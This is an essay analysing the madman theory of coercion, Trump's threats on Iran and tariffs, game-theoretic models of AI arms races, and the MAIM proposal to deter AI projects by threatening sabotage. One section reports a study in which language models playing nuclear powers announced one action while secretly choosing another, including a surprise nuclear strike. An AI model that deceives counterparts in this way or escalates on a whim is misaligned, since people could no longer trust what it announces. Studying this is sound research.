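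Trump damaged the credibility of his promises more directly with Iran. In 2018 he withdrew from the nuclear agreement negotiated under Barack Obama and imposed severe sanctions, although inspectors had certified that Iran was complying. Iran gradually abandoned its own commitments and conceded nothing on missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off a strike at the last minute. In January 2020 he had the Iranian commander Qassem Soleimani killed. Iran then fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, injuring more than two dozen of them, and Trump chose not to escalate.

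Seitz and Talmadge read these retreats as evidence that Trump cared about the costs of war, and they argue that this weakened his threats. They wrote before June 2025, when Trump ordered the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites. An Iranian official who had concluded from Trump's conduct in 2019 that he would always stop short would have been wrong.

The critics' explanations also conflict with each other. A government that thinks Trump is bluffing should not fear that he will attack after it gives in. The explanations are compatible if the government fears new demands and sanctions more than war, as Iran probably did. But a critic with three separate explanations for failure can account for almost any disappointing result. A fair test would need cases chosen without knowing how they ended, as McManus's disputes were.

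### Tariffs and allied spending in the second term

Carrying out a tariff threat, like carrying out a nuclear threat, hurts the country that makes it. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Yale Budget Lab estimated the tariffs Trump announced in the spring of 2025 could cost the average American household almost $5,000 that year. A rival might therefore doubt that a calculating president would keep them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the confusion as "strategic uncertainty", a refusal to tell the other side where the negotiation would end.

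The European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower barriers to American goods if Trump removed his tariffs, and Britain agreed to limited concessions. But Trump had not yet made any deals when he paused most of the tariffs for 90 days, after markets fell and American businesses protested. In May he temporarily cut the tariff on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 percent without getting any specific, substantive concession from Beijing.

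*Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) concludes that Trump was acquiring a reputation as reckless but still sensitive to costs. Some on Wall Street reportedly summed up this reputation as TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out". Fortune (2026) argues that it was easier for Nixon to seem mad because information was scarce during the Cold War. Diplomats and intelligence officers filtered the few signals that got through, so a president could seem unhinged for some time before anyone publicly explained his behavior. In contrast, everyone could see Trump's retreat from the tariffs within days.

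Seitz and Talmadge attribute the concessions Trump did win to America's economic strength. That seems right for Britain, which has much more to lose from a trade war than the United States does. But strength and a reputation for recklessness can work together. In the calculation used earlier, a target compares what it would lose by conceding with its loss from punishment, multiplied by how much compliance lowers the chance of being punished. If compliance lowers that chance by 20 percentage points, a country that would lose 100 from punishment should accept any concession that would lose it less than 20, while a country that would lose 30 should refuse anything above 6. The same erratic president could therefore frighten a weak trading partner and fail against a strong one. The European Union's concessions fit Seitz and Talmadge's explanation less well, because they class it with China as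 a formidable opponent.

Canada had trouble working out what to concede because Trump at various times cited low Canadian defense spending, fentanyl smuggling and unfair trade to justify his measures. In October 2025 he raised tariffs again because Ontario had paid for an advertising campaign for free trade. Canada had renegotiated the North American trade agreement at his demand in his first term, and he then reopened the replacement he had signed. Canadian officials could reasonably expect him to reopen the next agreement too.

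Defenders also point to allied military spending. At their June 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO members set a goal of spending 5 percent of national income on defense and related needs by 2035. Trump had suggested for years that he might not protect countries that spent too little. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine also gave them a strong reason to rearm, and nobody can observe what they would have spent under a more predictable president.

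Even if Trump's threats did move European governments, a threat to abandon allies differs from most threats because it can work without a promise to hold back if the target complies. An ally that buys more weapons pleases Washington and also protects itself in case Washington abandons it, so European governments had reason to spend more precisely because they did not trust Trump. North Korea would have become weaker by complying, so it needed to trust him first. The United States may get the spending it asked for but lose influence over how its allies use the money.

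### Simulated crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested unpredictability on AI models instead of people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 18 games against each other and three against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

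Payne calls Gemini "The Madman". Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with more than 70 percent for Claude and GPT-5.2. It won four of its 12 games against other models, while GPT-5.2 won six and Claude eight. Claude did better with more selective deception. It usually did what it had announced at low levels of conflict, which built trust, but often went further than announced at higher levels.

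These results seem to count against the madman theory, but they come from only 12 games. If every game had been an even contest, Gemini would still have won four or fewer about 19 percent of the time. Five of its eight losses were to Claude, and it won three and lost three against GPT-5.2.

The design also encouraged the behavior Payne was looking for. The instructions described one of the two leaders as "unpredictable", and Claude talked about exploiting an unpredictable reputation when it played that part. The models had presumably learned about Schelling and Nixon from their training texts, so their repetition of the theory is not independent evidence for it.

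Small changes in the setting also had large effects. GPT-5.2 won 75 percent of its games against other models when there was a deadline and none when there wasn't. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back. Human leaders' past behavior may similarly mislead rivals once their situation changes, but one game cannot show how common this is among people.

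The simulation has a more basic weakness as evidence about people. The madman theory is about frightening an opponent into giving something up, but in 21 games no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, not even a minimal one. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks, and even then they only reduced their level of aggression. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

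## How an unpredictable rival affects the decision to race

A government can start an AI race simply because it suspects that its rival will race and dislikes being left behind, even if it threatens no one and has little desire to win. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is best for both sides but being the only one to hold back is worst. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side would race whatever the other did. In a stag hunt, two governments that understood each other's wishes could both hold back, since neither would gain by cheating. Mutual restraint becomes harder when one government cannot rule out that the other is a committed racer, who will race regardless.

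### How a few committed racers set off the rest

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved that even a very small chance of facing a rival who will arm no matter what can lead every player to arm. In their game, two players decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. A player who stays unarmed while the other arms suffers a large loss, and one who arms alone makes a small gain. A player whose cost is below that gain will arm whatever the other does.

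Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is 10, the gain is 0.08, and the costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Only 1 percent of players would arm whatever their rival did. But that gives a player whose cost is 0.15 a 1 percent chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 0.1, and arming is slightly better once the possible gain is included. When such players arm, the share that arms rises to 2.2 percent, which makes arming the better choice for everyone with a cost up to 0.30. As this repeats, half of all players arm by the twelfth step and all of them by the fifteenth.

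The political scientist Robert Jervis attributed such spirals partly to leaders who fail to understand them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the players fully understand the spiral but still arm, because each correctly expects the other to do so.

The result depends on how the costs are distributed. If F(c) is the share of players with a cost below c, and d is the loss from being caught unarmed, everyone arms when

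F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c

The left side is the loss a player with cost c expects from staying unarmed if everyone keener to arm than it is does so. Evenly spread costs always meet this condition if the highest cost is below d. If keen players are rare enough, the spiral stops partway. The spiral may not start at all if both players' costs almost certainly lie close to the same known value. General uncertainty about a rival's motives therefore does more harm than a remote chance that an otherwise familiar rival is a fanatic.

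Leaders can create that uncertainty by the way they talk. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) quote the scholar Hans Morgenthau, who traced some of Europe's insecurity before 1914 to "the erratic character of the imperialistic utterances of William II", the German emperor. They warn that historians will always disagree about whether a given war came from fear, greed or honor, so the example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

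### An illustration for AI

The same reasoning applies to two governments, or two labs, deciding whether to race for advanced AI. The payoffs below are invented and show only how the mechanism works.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | t | 2 |

Here t is a player's payoff from racing alone. Only that player knows it, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. A leader who strongly wants supremacy has a high t, and one who strongly fears losing control of the technology has a low t. A player with t above 4 is a committed racer.

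Suppose that players race if their t is above some cutoff t*. The rival then restrains with probability t*/T. A player exactly at the cutoff must find both choices equally good, so

4(t*/T) = t*(t*/T) + 2(1 − t*/T)

which simplifies to

t*² − 6t* + 2T = 0

The larger root, t* = 3 + √(9 − 2T), gives the outcome with the most restraint.

| T | Would always race | Do race | A player with t below 3 expects |
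|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| 4.2 | 4.8% | 10% | 3.6 |
| 4.5 | 11% | 33% | 2.7 |
| 4.6 | 13% | 100% | 2 |

At T = 4.2, the committed racers frighten about as many others into racing, and the spiral stops there. Above T = 4.5, the equation has no solution and everyone races. Raising T from 4.5 to 4.6 adds only two percentage points of committed racers, but the share that races jumps from a third to 100%. A government whose rival was becoming slightly more alarming might see little change in anyone's behavior until restraint collapsed.

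These figures are also the best case. If each player is sure the other will race, both race at any value of T, because racing then yields 2 and restraint yields 0.

A committed racer in this example has extreme preferences, but impulsiveness has the same effect. If T is 4, no calculating player would always race. But if each player has some chance of racing on a whim, restraint collapses when that chance passes 11 percent, the same limit as before. Volatility can also have this effect. If each government sees a 12 percent chance that the other will drop its restraint halfway through, neither will show restraint in the first place. The kind of madness matters a great deal in McManus's account of coercion, but a single decision to race depends only on how likely the rival is to race.

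Baliga and Sjöström note that the contagion requires mutual distrust and cannot occur if both sides know one player's preferences. Suppose T = 4.6 and everyone knows that one player's t is 2. That player will restrain, because a 13 percent chance of facing a committed racer is too small to justify racing. The other player can foresee this and will also restrain unless it is a committed racer. The chance of a race falls from certainty to 13 percent, even though the other player is still just as unpredictable.

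### Whether talking helps

Baliga and Sjöström found a way for messages between players to be informative even though lying carries no penalty. Every player has a reason to claim to be peaceful, because each wants the other to hold back. In their solution, very tough players and peaceful ones both send a friendly message, while fairly tough players send a hostile one. Fairly tough players care most about matching what the other side does, and sending a hostile message lets them predict it. If both messages are hostile, both players hold back, since neither is a committed racer. If the messages differ, both arm. If both are friendly, peaceful players hold back and very tough ones arm.

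With the numbers from the arms race above, their equations imply that about 80 percent of players are peaceful, 6 percent fairly tough and 14 percent very tough. Both sides hold back 65 percent of the time, only one arms 22 percent of the time, and both arm 13 percent of the time. If the two sides could not talk, both would always arm. As the gain from arming alone shrinks toward zero, the chance that either side arms also approaches zero.

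Peaceful players are sometimes harmed by trusting a rival. Baliga and Sjöström compare Germany's hostile response to Winston Churchill's offer of a "naval holiday" with the naval accord of 1935, in which Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's without intending to keep his word. No system of messages can prevent this, because a committed racer will never identify himself if doing so puts his rival on guard.

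The solution also requires a stable link between what a leader says and what he will do. If his messages are friendly or hostile according to his mood, they carry no information about his plans, and his rival faces the same decision as if the two could not communicate. Communication also helps little if committed racers are common, because a rival who expects to face one will race whatever he hears.

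### When knowing more about a rival raises the danger

These games leave out safety precautions and the question of who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both in an early model of an AI race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from 0 to µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance that the winner avoids disaster equals its safety level. To each team, its own safe victory is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

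"Racing to the Precipice" concludes that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For two teams with µ (the importance of capability relative to safety) at 1.5 and the maximum enmity of 1, its formulas give a 25 percent chance of disaster in that case, 50 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 52 percent if everyone knows everything. Knowledge adds risk because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. At an enmity of 0.5, the three figures fall to 0, 33 and 30 percent, so full openness becomes slightly safer than private knowledge.

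All of these teams maximize expected utility, which limits how far they will go. A rational team that is behind accepts less safety only while the better chance of winning is worth the added risk of disaster, so the leader can keep some precautions. This changes if one of the two teams is replaced by a committed racer who takes no precautions. If the racer is ahead, he wins and disaster is certain. If he is behind, the leader's precautions help only if it wins, so it can take only as many as its lead allows. With open information and an enmity of 0.5, the replacement raises the chance of disaster from 30 to 76 percent. The committed racer is an extension of the model and an extreme case of recklessness. Armstrong and his co-authors set aside enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

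Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, corrected one of the model's assumptions. In the earlier version the better performer always wins, whereas real research involves luck. They added a measure of "decisiveness", m, and made the first state's chance of winning

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores and e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and 65 percent if m is 6.

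In a more decisive race, a small lead matters more, so skimping on safety is more tempting and risk is usually higher. Openness leads states to compete less if they find they are far apart, and harder if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that open information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with high enmity, it becomes riskier when decisiveness (m) reaches about 6. They think states probably see a race as more decisive when they expect fast and certain progress, which would put today's AI competition among the more dangerous races.

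The best historical case that Emery-Xu and his co-authors offer is Khrushchev's bluff about his missiles. The US Air Force estimated in 1957 that he could have hundreds by 1959. Khrushchev had hoped the Americans would give up, but they built faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and his co-authors attribute this buildup to American uncertainty about Soviet capability, but uncertainty about Khrushchev's intentions would explain it equally well.

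In their model, as in Armstrong's, states are unsure only about capability. Each state knows that its rival is calculating and how much its rival minds losing. Learning that a rival is far behind is less reassuring if that rival might be a committed racer. In their main example, capabilities run from 0 to 1.44. At m = 6, a state with the largest possible lead that takes every precaution would still lose about 7 percent of the time to a rival that takes none. With a lead of 1, it would lose half the time.

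Information about a rival's aims has a different effect from information about its progress. In the AI illustration at T = 4.6, everyone races when aims are secret. If both players' values of t became public before they chose, they could avoid a race unless at least one was a committed racer, and the chance of that is 24 percent. Washington and Beijing might therefore gain from explaining what would make them race, even if they keep their models' capabilities secret. But the best evidence that a government is not racing is often what its labs are training, so it is hard to reveal aims without also revealing progress.

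### Restraint out of self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest, despite the usual objection that a rival would keep going. In their model, two rational states each choose once whether to pause or race. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the technology, with ruinous results for both. Roussel and colleagues take that figure from surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge that it is very uncertain. The most important variable is C, which measures how bad a loss of control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

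Suppose that the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is moderate (σ = 0.2 in their notation). According to their formulas, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if C is at least 0.76. It will pause while its rival races only if C is at least 2.16. This creates three situations:

- **C below 0.76.** Both states race, out of fear that the other will get there first.
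- **C between 0.76 and 2.16.** Each state wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust.
- **C above 2.16.** Both states pause, and neither needs to trust the other.

When one state is well ahead, a fourth situation is possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

A small chance that a rival is committed to racing makes little difference to a state that is sure of its own estimate of C. If the rival has a 10 percent chance of being committed and would otherwise pause, the level of C needed for the state to pause rises only from 0.76 to 0.83. At a 50 percent chance, it rises to 1.21. If C is above 2.16, the state would pause even if it were certain that its rival would race. But pausing alone would only reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 10 percent, from 15 percent if both raced, because the rival would win 68 percent of the time.

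The model has a weakness in assuming that both states face the same cost, C, and know its value. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about that cost to later work. If each government makes its own private estimate, some will be close to the threshold for racing, and a 10 percent doubt about their rival will be enough to make them race. Their rivals must allow for that, which starts the spiral Baliga and Sjöström describe.

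Roussel and his co-authors argue that governments are coming to see the cost as higher, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023 onward. Most of the polls are American, and none of this evidence shows what Xi Jinping or Donald Trump believes. The size of the prize also matters. If winning brings only 70 percent of the advantage assumed above, the two thresholds fall to 0.23 and 1.22, so skeptics like Fearon and Ding, who doubt that a lead would be decisive, indirectly strengthen the case for restraint.

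Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. They name three dangers for a state that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, or humans may lose control of AI. They allow for leaders who calculate badly. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or may accept a large risk of losing control because defeat seems worse, the reasoning behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

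If some developers are reckless, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. A 2020 survey counted 72 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of pressing ahead recklessly, the chance that at least one would do so would be 52 percent. This overstates the danger, because few of those projects could afford to build a frontier model. But even ten capable developers, each with an independent 5 percent chance, would bring the figure to 40 percent.

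Rendall and colleagues see more evidence that the United States is committed to racing than that China is. Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", while China, at least in public, does not obviously behave as though it were racing to superintelligence. Chinese secrecy makes this hard to check. If Rendall and colleagues are right, Americans who treat China as already committed to racing could push it to commit.

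Third parties can encourage this mistake. In Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, a hawkish extremist sends a public message that makes both players more aggressive, although neither is better off. Rendall and his co-authors note that much of the lobbying that relies on the race narrative comes from the technology industry, which has an interest in policies that favor competition. Lobbyists' warnings can have the same effect even when they are sincere, as some no doubt are.

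One of their proposals, that states share methods for keeping AI under control, would still help if the rival were a committed racer. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A leader determined to win does not want to lose control of what he builds. He would probably adopt a method that took little time, though he might refuse one that slowed him down.

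### When fear of a reckless rival produces caution

In the cases discussed so far, a rival who may race makes racing more attractive, but in other situations such a rival makes it less attractive. In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017), Baliga distinguishes games of escalation, in which aggression provokes aggression, from games of deterrence, such as chicken, in which a player who expects aggression backs down. He says that leaders should work out which game they are in before deciding how to act.

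Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, give the example of two countries that could send soldiers into a disputed territory. Either could take it easily if the other stayed out, but if both send soldiers, they risk a war that would do more harm than the territory is worth. Fear of a very hostile opponent leads moderate players to stay out. The opponent, knowing this, becomes bolder, and more moderates give way. If one side seems more hostile from the start, the difference grows, and the milder side is intimidated while the other becomes very aggressive.

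Changing one number turns the AI illustration into this kind of game. Suppose that if both sides race, the result is a disaster worth −2 to each, while a player who restrains alone still gets 0. Let T be 6, so that a third of players would want to race if they were sure their rival would not. The cutoff now solves t*² − 2t* − 2T = 0, and only 23 percent race. The next table adds a 20 percent chance that a leader will race on impulse.

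| Who may race on impulse | A races | B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23% | 23% | 5% |
| Only A | 45% | 6% | 3% |
| A and B | 33% | 33% | 11% |

When only A may act on impulse, B becomes much more cautious and the worst outcome grows less likely. But A races nearly half the time, partly because he can count on B's caution, which gives a leader in his position a reason to look reckless. If both leaders look reckless, the chance that both race is twice as high as when neither looks reckless, because the caution of the calculating players no longer makes up for the impulses.

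Whether AI competition is a game of escalation or of deterrence depends on what a government thinks it would suffer by letting a rival race alone. *The strategy and technology of conflict* associates escalation with conflicts in which losses are small and the first mover has a large advantage. A government that thinks the first superintelligence will bring lasting dominance, and that engineers will probably keep control of it, is in a game of escalation. A government that expects two hurried projects to end in catastrophe, or expects a race to provoke an attack, as models of preemption assume, is closer to a game of deterrence. Roussel's example fits the pattern of escalation, because a racing rival always makes a pause harder to justify.

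The two governments may also disagree about which game they are playing. An American president who thought Chinese leaders feared a catastrophic race might talk recklessly to make them hold back. If they mainly feared being left behind, the same talk would convince them they had to race.

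## Deterring an AI project by threatening to sabotage it

A government that fears losing an AI race can try to stop its rival instead of speeding up its own work. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would do this, and that the threat could help keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Under the arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

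### The proposal

The threatened sabotage ranges in severity from covert interference with a training run, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities, to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The trigger is a project that could upset the balance of power. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans and design their own successors.

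Hendrycks and his co-authors think this kind of deterrence already exists, because a rival that controls a superintelligence can dominate other states, and one that loses control of it puts everyone in danger. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that states also have the means to sabotage a rival's project, because frontier AI depends on huge data centers that are hard to hide, security at most labs is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. Intelligence and cyber agencies routinely spy on rival technology and prepare to disrupt it, so the threat exists even if no government announces it.

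Because such a situation could easily lead to war, the proposal includes ways to make it more stable. States would start with mild sabotage and escalate step by step. They would tell each other which projects they could not accept and open their data centers to inspection. They would also build those data centers away from populated areas and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals became alarmed.

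Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the claim that it should. He breaks the prediction into three steps, with China making the threat. He sees a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that the prediction is right. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points gives 15 percent, and raising each by ten gives 39 percent.

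The first step is open to doubt even if China's analysts follow American AI closely. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a state from a rival with superintelligence, Beijing has less reason to panic. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans succeed first, then copy their work and put it to better use. In that case, China would gain more from spying on American labs than from damaging them.

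### A red line that developers may not see

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. A rival must not be able to do what is forbidden without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor it, and both must know where it is.

Abecassis thinks fully automated research comes too late to serve as a red line, because a state that reached it might be close to a decisive weapon. States can also approach it in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. METR estimates that Anthropic is advancing at twice its historical rate, for example, but nobody has agreed how large a speedup is tolerable. A lab could even cross the line by accident, because training a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research, by an amount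 its developers cannot predict.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because a lab may start a recursion without knowing it, while a government that blacks out another country's power grid knows it has done something provocative.

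This kind of ambiguity also depends on a leader whose reactions stay within a known range. If he protests about one training run and ignores a larger one three months later, his rivals cannot work out where the line is. If the government being threatened keeps reversing its AI policy, its rivals cannot easily tell whether a new data center is part of a bid for dominance or part of a plan that will be abandoned by the next quarter.

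### What an alarm is worth

Even an agreed red line cannot deter a rival if nobody can tell when the rival crosses it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons why crossings are hard to detect. First, chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much, as DeepSeek showed in January 2025. Second, progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. Third, the work is spread across many labs, including at least a dozen in the United States. Fourth, spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so monitoring can raise tensions.

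A government could therefore miss a real bid, or mistake a large but harmless project for one. In Arnold's example, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

When real bids for dominance are rare, most of the alarms a government raises about a rival's AI program could be false. In a hypothetical example, a government examines a rival's program 1,000 times, and a real bid is under way in 50 of those cases. Its analysts detect 80 percent of the real bids, which gives 40 correct alarms. They also raise an alarm in 10 percent of the 950 innocent cases, which gives 95 false ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, are correct.

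A calculating leader who receives this alarm compares the harm that sabotage might prevent with the harm it might do. Suppose an unopposed bid would do his country 100 units of harm, and sabotage would always work but do an expected 20 units of harm through retaliation and escalation. He should then sabotage the project if the probability of a real bid is above 20 percent. If he expected sabotage to do 50 units of harm, the threshold would be 50 percent.

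| Leader acts if the probability exceeds | What he does | Innocent programs attacked | Real bids missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ignores a single alarm | 0 | 50 |
| 20% | Acts on every alarm | 95 | 10 |
| 1% | Attacks even without an alarm | 950 | 0 |

The last row follows from the same arithmetic as the others, though it may look absurd. When the analysts see nothing, there is still a 1.2 percent chance that they have missed a real bid, and a leader who is frightened enough of losing will not accept even that risk.

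If a volatile leader's threshold for attacking drifts between 20 and 50 percent with his mood or his standing at home, he may attack over one alarm and ignore the next on identical evidence. His rival cannot prevent this by behaving well, because an innocent program sets off alarms too. If analysts reassessed such a program every quarter, with an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one within three years would be 72 percent.

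If a leader's volatile conduct persuades other countries that the prior probability of a bid is 20 percent rather than 5, the same alarm means a real bid 67 percent of the time. A cautious opponent with a threshold of 50 percent, who would have ignored the alarm before, now acts on it. The leader's volatility may also protect him, but only if fear of wild retaliation raises the opponent's threshold above the probability that the bid is real. If that fear raises the expected cost of sabotage from 50 to 70, the threshold rises to 70 percent and the opponent holds back.

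Better information would make alarms much more reliable. If inspections cut the false alarm rate from 10 to 1 percent, the probability that an alarm signals a real bid would rise from 30 to 81 percent. With the false alarm rate still at 10 percent, a second alarm from an independent source would raise that probability from 30 to 77 percent. Two agencies that misread the same evidence, such as a stockpile of chips, would not be independent sources.

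Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspections to detect. The state could threaten something else until the rival opened its data centers, but the rival would regard that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja rightly say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states threaten sabotage. But a standing policy of sabotage makes a state more likely to act on a false alarm.

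### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, disputed MAIM's credibility in 2025. Their main objection, which Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

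A delay might be enough in a close race. If the leader is three months ahead, losing six months would put it behind. But both sides can use sabotage. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both down but didn't deter either from continuing.

The RAND analysts also asked why a state would give up a project just because a rival might sabotage it. If success is worth 100 and sabotage works 90 percent of the time, continuing has an expected gain of 10, before subtracting the project's costs, while halting gains nothing. To deter the state, its rival would have to add a punishment worth more than 11 whenever the sabotage succeeded. If sabotage worked only half the time, the punishment would have to exceed 100. A prize ten times larger would require punishments ten times larger. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence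 strategy is wrong* makes the related argument that a potentially infinite prize can undo deterrence entirely.

This calculation supports Abecassis's conclusion that MAIM would have to rely on punishment as well as denial. Deterrence by denial makes an action likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm in response even if the action succeeds. Punishment would mean attacking targets beyond the AI project, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

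Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival who keeps racing, because the threat makes him spend money on protection and may steer him away from the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion. This is a reasonable case for slowing a rival down, which is a more modest aim than deterring him.

A rival may think no sane leader would attack a nuclear power over a research project. The madman theory addresses this kind of doubt. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might dismiss another. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with after the bombing of June 2025, while China and the United States both have them.

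Erratic leaders are also harder to deter. Abecassis's last condition is that the target responds to what it stands to gain or lose, and he warns that domestic pressure or a leader's psychology could lead to decisions that look irrational to outsiders. A leader who believes his country's survival depends on winning may accept risks he would normally refuse.

### The promise not to attack anyway

The threat of sabotage deters a rival only if restraint makes sabotage less likely, as the earlier inequality between threat and assurance requires. In the example above, a leader who acts on every alarm sabotages 80 percent of real bids and 10 percent of innocent programs, so a rival that abandons its bid cuts its risk of sabotage by 70 percentage points.

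Suppose that the leader also attacks on impulse in 30 percent of cases when there is no alarm. He now sabotages 86 percent of real bids and 37 percent of innocent programs, so a rival's restraint cuts its risk of sabotage by only 49 percentage points. If he instead ignored 30 percent of his alarms, he would sabotage 56 percent of real bids and 7 percent of innocent programs, which is the same difference. A leader who attacks at random loses as much leverage as one who hesitates at random equally often, and a volatile leader may do both.

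Assurance also has to cover what the threatening side does with its own AI. Delaney thinks that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate. China would have to accept limits in return. The United States might also have to convince China that it would not use a lead to overthrow the Chinese government, and Delaney doubts that any promise made beforehand could bind the United States once it was dominant. He mentions the unusual possibility of building American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments or to create a successor without the same safeguard. In principle this promise could outlast the president who made it. But China would have to verify it inside the most secret software in the United States, and Delaney suspects that Washington would not want to constrain itself so tightly.

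### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

The proposed ladder of escalation is meant to give both sides time to talk. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and other small-scale sabotage, so that Washington could see how serious China was before anyone fired a missile. Even if the two sides had never agreed on a red line, Washington would learn from the first attacks that it had crossed one.

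Sabotage deters only if the target understands what has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since a project can fail whether or not anyone knows who sabotaged it. That is true of denial, but a government cannot learn from an anonymous failure which project to stop or whom to negotiate with. Similarly, the Soviet Union could not tell from Nixon's 1969 alert what he wanted it to do.

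After an apparent attack on its AI project, an impulsive government might retaliate at once, without waiting for evidence as a calmer one might, and hit the wrong country. Delaney, like Hendrycks and Khoja, points out that Russia could have more reason than China to attack American projects because it has little chance of winning an AI race. An American president might blame Beijing for Moscow's sabotage, or for an ordinary technical fault. A direct channel for explaining AI incidents would help if the president were willing to wait for the explanation and believe it.

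Fear of sabotage could also start a conflict on its own. Arnold describes leaders who expect to be attacked if their rivals think they are close to superintelligence, and who conclude that they should attack first. Schelling described this instability in 1960. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

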